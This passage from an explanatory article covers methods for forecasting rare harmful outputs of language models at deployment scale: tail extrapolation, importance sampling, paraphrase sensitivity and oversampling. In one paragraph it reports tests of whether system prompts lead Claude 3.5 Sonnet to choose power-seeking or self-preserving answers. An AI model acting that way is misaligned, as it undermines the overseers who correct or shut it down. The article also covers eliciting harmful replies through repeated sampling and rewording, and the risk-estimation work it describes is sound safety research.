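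| Number of queries | Q(n) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

The riskiest query in the test fails about once in 10,000 replies, but the riskiest of 100,000 queries should fail about once in 60.

The forecast is sensitive to the top scores. If Q(1,000) had come out about three times higher by chance, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 6.4%, and if it had been three times lower, the forecast would be 0.3%. Fitting ten scores instead of two reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

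The theory also doesn't guarantee a Gumbel tail. Jones and colleagues argue for one by analogy with training, since searching more queries for the highest probability is also a kind of optimisation, and in training a model's loss falls as a power of the computing used. The forecast will be too low if the scores have a heavier tail, because the true curve then bends upwards, and too high if the scores have a ceiling. Evaluators can check the line only over the range they have observed.

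### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100,000 machine-written queries on each of 19 topics. To avoid sampling huge numbers of replies, they directly calculated the probability that a model would give one particular harmful answer.

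They divided the queries into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, then forecast the worst-query risk in each deployment. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal distribution, which uses all the test scores instead of only the highest. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Queries in test | Line through top ten scores | Log-normal fit |
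|---|---|---|
| 100 | **2.0** | 2.4 |
| 200 | **1.7** | 2.4 |
| 500 | **1.6** | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | **1.3** | 2.3 |
| Average | **1.7** | 2.4 |

On a log10 scale, an error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, and 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The line's forecasts improve with larger tests, probably because the ten highest scores are the top 10% of 100 queries but the top 1% of 1,000, where the tail pattern should hold better. The forecasts were within a factor of ten in 72% of cases, so some of the remaining errors must have been very large. Most of the probabilities were tiny, though, and the average error was less than 2 percentage points.

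The line underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. An unbiased method would underestimate it about half the time, so the line tends to overestimate. For a decision about release, that is safer than underestimating.

Much of the line's remaining error comes from which queries happen to be in the test set. When Jones and colleagues forecast behaviour frequency, the line's forecasts were off by an average of 0.8 powers of ten, compared with 3.7 for the log-normal fit. Averaging the line's forecasts over many test sets cut the error to 0.4, but a developer normally has only one test set.

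The forecasts were more accurate in a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, based on counts of sampled replies that contained key information. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5, compared with 0.47 for assuming that deployment would be no worse than the riskiest test query. The deployments in this experiment had at most 10,000 queries.

The team also tested whether different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. On single questions, the line's forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. When the team combined each system prompt's results over ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

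### Importance sampling over replies

The probability of one fixed answer leaves out other harmful replies. Measuring the full p(x) by plain sampling is slow, because a query that fails once in 10,000 replies needs tens of thousands of replies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to reduce the number needed. Its weights apply to the replies to a fixed query, whereas Mandoline's weights corrected for a different mix of inputs.

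They sample k replies from an altered model that fails more often, then weight each failure by how likely the real model is to give the same reply:

p(x) ≈ (1/k) · Σ failureᵢ · (probability of reply i under the real model / its probability under the altered model)

Suppose the altered model fails in 20% of replies, and each failing reply is 2,000 times as likely under it as under the real model. A sample of 500 replies from the altered model contains about 100 failures, each with a weight of 1/2,000, so the real model's estimated failure rate is 1 in 10,000. A plain sample of 500 replies from the real model would contain no failures 95% of the time.

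Angell and colleagues tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark. Their estimates generally matched those from 10,000 plain samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The plain estimates are also uncertain when failures are rare. For example, ten failures in 10,000 replies give a 95% interval of about 0.05% to 0.18%. The method also needs access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of which replies are harmful.

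A more serious risk is that the altered model produces only some kinds of failure. Suppose it makes half of the real model's failures common but leaves the other half rare. A sample of 500 would probably contain none of the rare half, and the estimate would be about 50% too low. The effective sample size might still look good, because it is calculated only from the sampled replies. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this problem under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, which estimates probabilities as low as one in a billion on two small models.

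One safeguard is to compare methods that make different assumptions. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) computes an extrapolated estimate and an importance-sampled estimate from the same batch of failures. The extrapolation works only if the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line. Importance sampling doesn't require this, but it can miss failures that the altered model rarely produces. A large gap between the estimates is a warning, although agreement doesn't prove that both are right.

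### Repeated replies and reworded requests

Sampling more replies can change which model looks safer. Angell and colleagues first took one reply per request from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, always choosing the most probable next word, and each model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 random replies per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of requests and Qwen to 63.9%. They also report that a Llama model that had looked safer than Qwen lost its lead after about 1,000 replies per request.

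These percentages apply to a user who repeats the same request many times. A request that gets an unsafe reply once in 10,000 attempts on average has a 63% chance of getting at least one in 10,000 attempts, but someone who asks once will almost certainly get a safe reply.

Ordinary rewording also changed the estimated risk, often by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 versions of each request without trying to make them more effective. In one case, the estimated risk rose from about one in a million for the original wording to 19% for the riskiest version. If users were equally likely to choose any of the 25 versions, and the other 24 each had a risk of one in a million, the average risk would be 0.8%, thousands of times the estimate for the original.

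Evaluators need to know how often people use each wording, as well as how often they make each request. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) treats the two frequencies as separate parts of a reliability estimate. A list of paraphrases gives possible wordings but not how often people use them.

Angell and colleagues also used estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%. If F is the share of test queries with a failure probability at or below a threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries has a failure probability above it is 1 − Fⁿ. The predictions were accurate, but the random split could put versions of the same request on both sides, so a test on entirely new requests would be harder.

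### A larger deployment and a different one

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Their forecast corrects for the larger number of queries in deployment, but not for a shift in their distribution. Their experiments don't test the effect of such a shift, because each simulated deployment came from the same collection as its test set.

A known change in the mix of queries can sometimes be treated as a change in scale. In the worked forecast, suppose all the riskiest queries belong to one kind of request, which makes up 1% of the test but 10% of deployment. If the risks within that kind stay the same, 100,000 deployment queries contain as many of these requests as a million queries with the test's mix. The forecast should then rise from 1.7% to 6.5%.

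If evaluators know only that no kind of query will be more than 1/α times as common in deployment as in the test, they can use the forecast for n/α queries as a cautious forecast for n. This is the same limit used for the worst α share. With a threefold limit and 100,000 expected queries, they would use the forecast for 300,000. This doesn't cover kinds of query that are missing from the test.

Adding queries from the wrong population doesn't help a tail forecast, just as it doesn't help a plain test mean. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) found that estimates of rare, excessively long or repetitive replies varied substantially with the method used to generate prompts. They present their results as controlled comparisons between models, not as estimates of how often users would see these failures.

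Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small beta test. Like replay, this works less well if the new model attracts new uses. Attackers may also adapt to the model. The team also suggests updating the forecast during deployment, which would reduce both problems.

The queries must also be independent. If 1,000 test queries consist of 100 groups of ten near-copies that always succeed or fail together, the test has only 100 independent trials. If no queries fail, the upper bound on the failure rate is then about 3%, not 0.3%.

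### Oversampling risky queries

Evaluators who know which requests are risky can test more of them and weight the results back to their share of deployment, as in post-stratification. Suppose risky requests make up 1% of deployment and fail once in 1,000 uses. A plain test of 10,000 queries would include about 100 risky requests and probably produce no failures. Giving half of the test to risky requests would produce about five failures in 5,000. Weighting that rate by the 1% share gives 10 failures per million uses. The method also corrects for some kinds of shift. If the share of risky requests later rises to 5%, evaluators can update the estimate to 50 per million without further testing.

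The weighting is essential because a test designed to find failures doesn't measure how often users meet them. Zhao cites a study of IBM software in which about a third of the observed faults belonged to a class that caused a failure only once in about 5,000 years of use on average. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, a tenth as many as removing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

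Like any reweighting, oversampling requires correct deployment shares, stable failure rates within groups, and overlap between the test and deployment. It also requires enough testing of ordinary requests. In the example, finding no failures in 5,000 ordinary requests is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.06%. Since these requests make up 99% of deployment, they could cause about 590 failures per million uses, far more than the 10 from risky requests. Without other evidence that ordinary requests are safe, the evaluators know the failure rate well only for the risky 1%.

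Kim and colleagues tested a method that learns where to oversample. They used school maths problems with interchangeable names and numbers, about 100,000 versions of each, and took the majority answer from several replies. Failures were often concentrated in particular values. On one problem, 82% of the errors by a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. The method gradually samples more of the values that cause errors, then reweights the results to correct for the oversampling.

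It also draws some samples from the original mix. If these make up 10% of the final sampling distribution, no weight can exceed 10, and any version that could appear in the original mix can still appear in the test, though a very rare failure may not turn up.

In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer trials than plain sampling for an equally precise estimate. In most cases the reduction was far smaller, and there was almost none when errors were spread widely. Kim and colleagues reported reductions only for problems where they had seen enough failures to make a reliable estimate. They also chose the mix of versions, so they knew the correct weights exactly, whereas a developer has to estimate them from use. Where a model made no errors in a million trials, the upper end of the 99% interval was still 5.3 failures per million.
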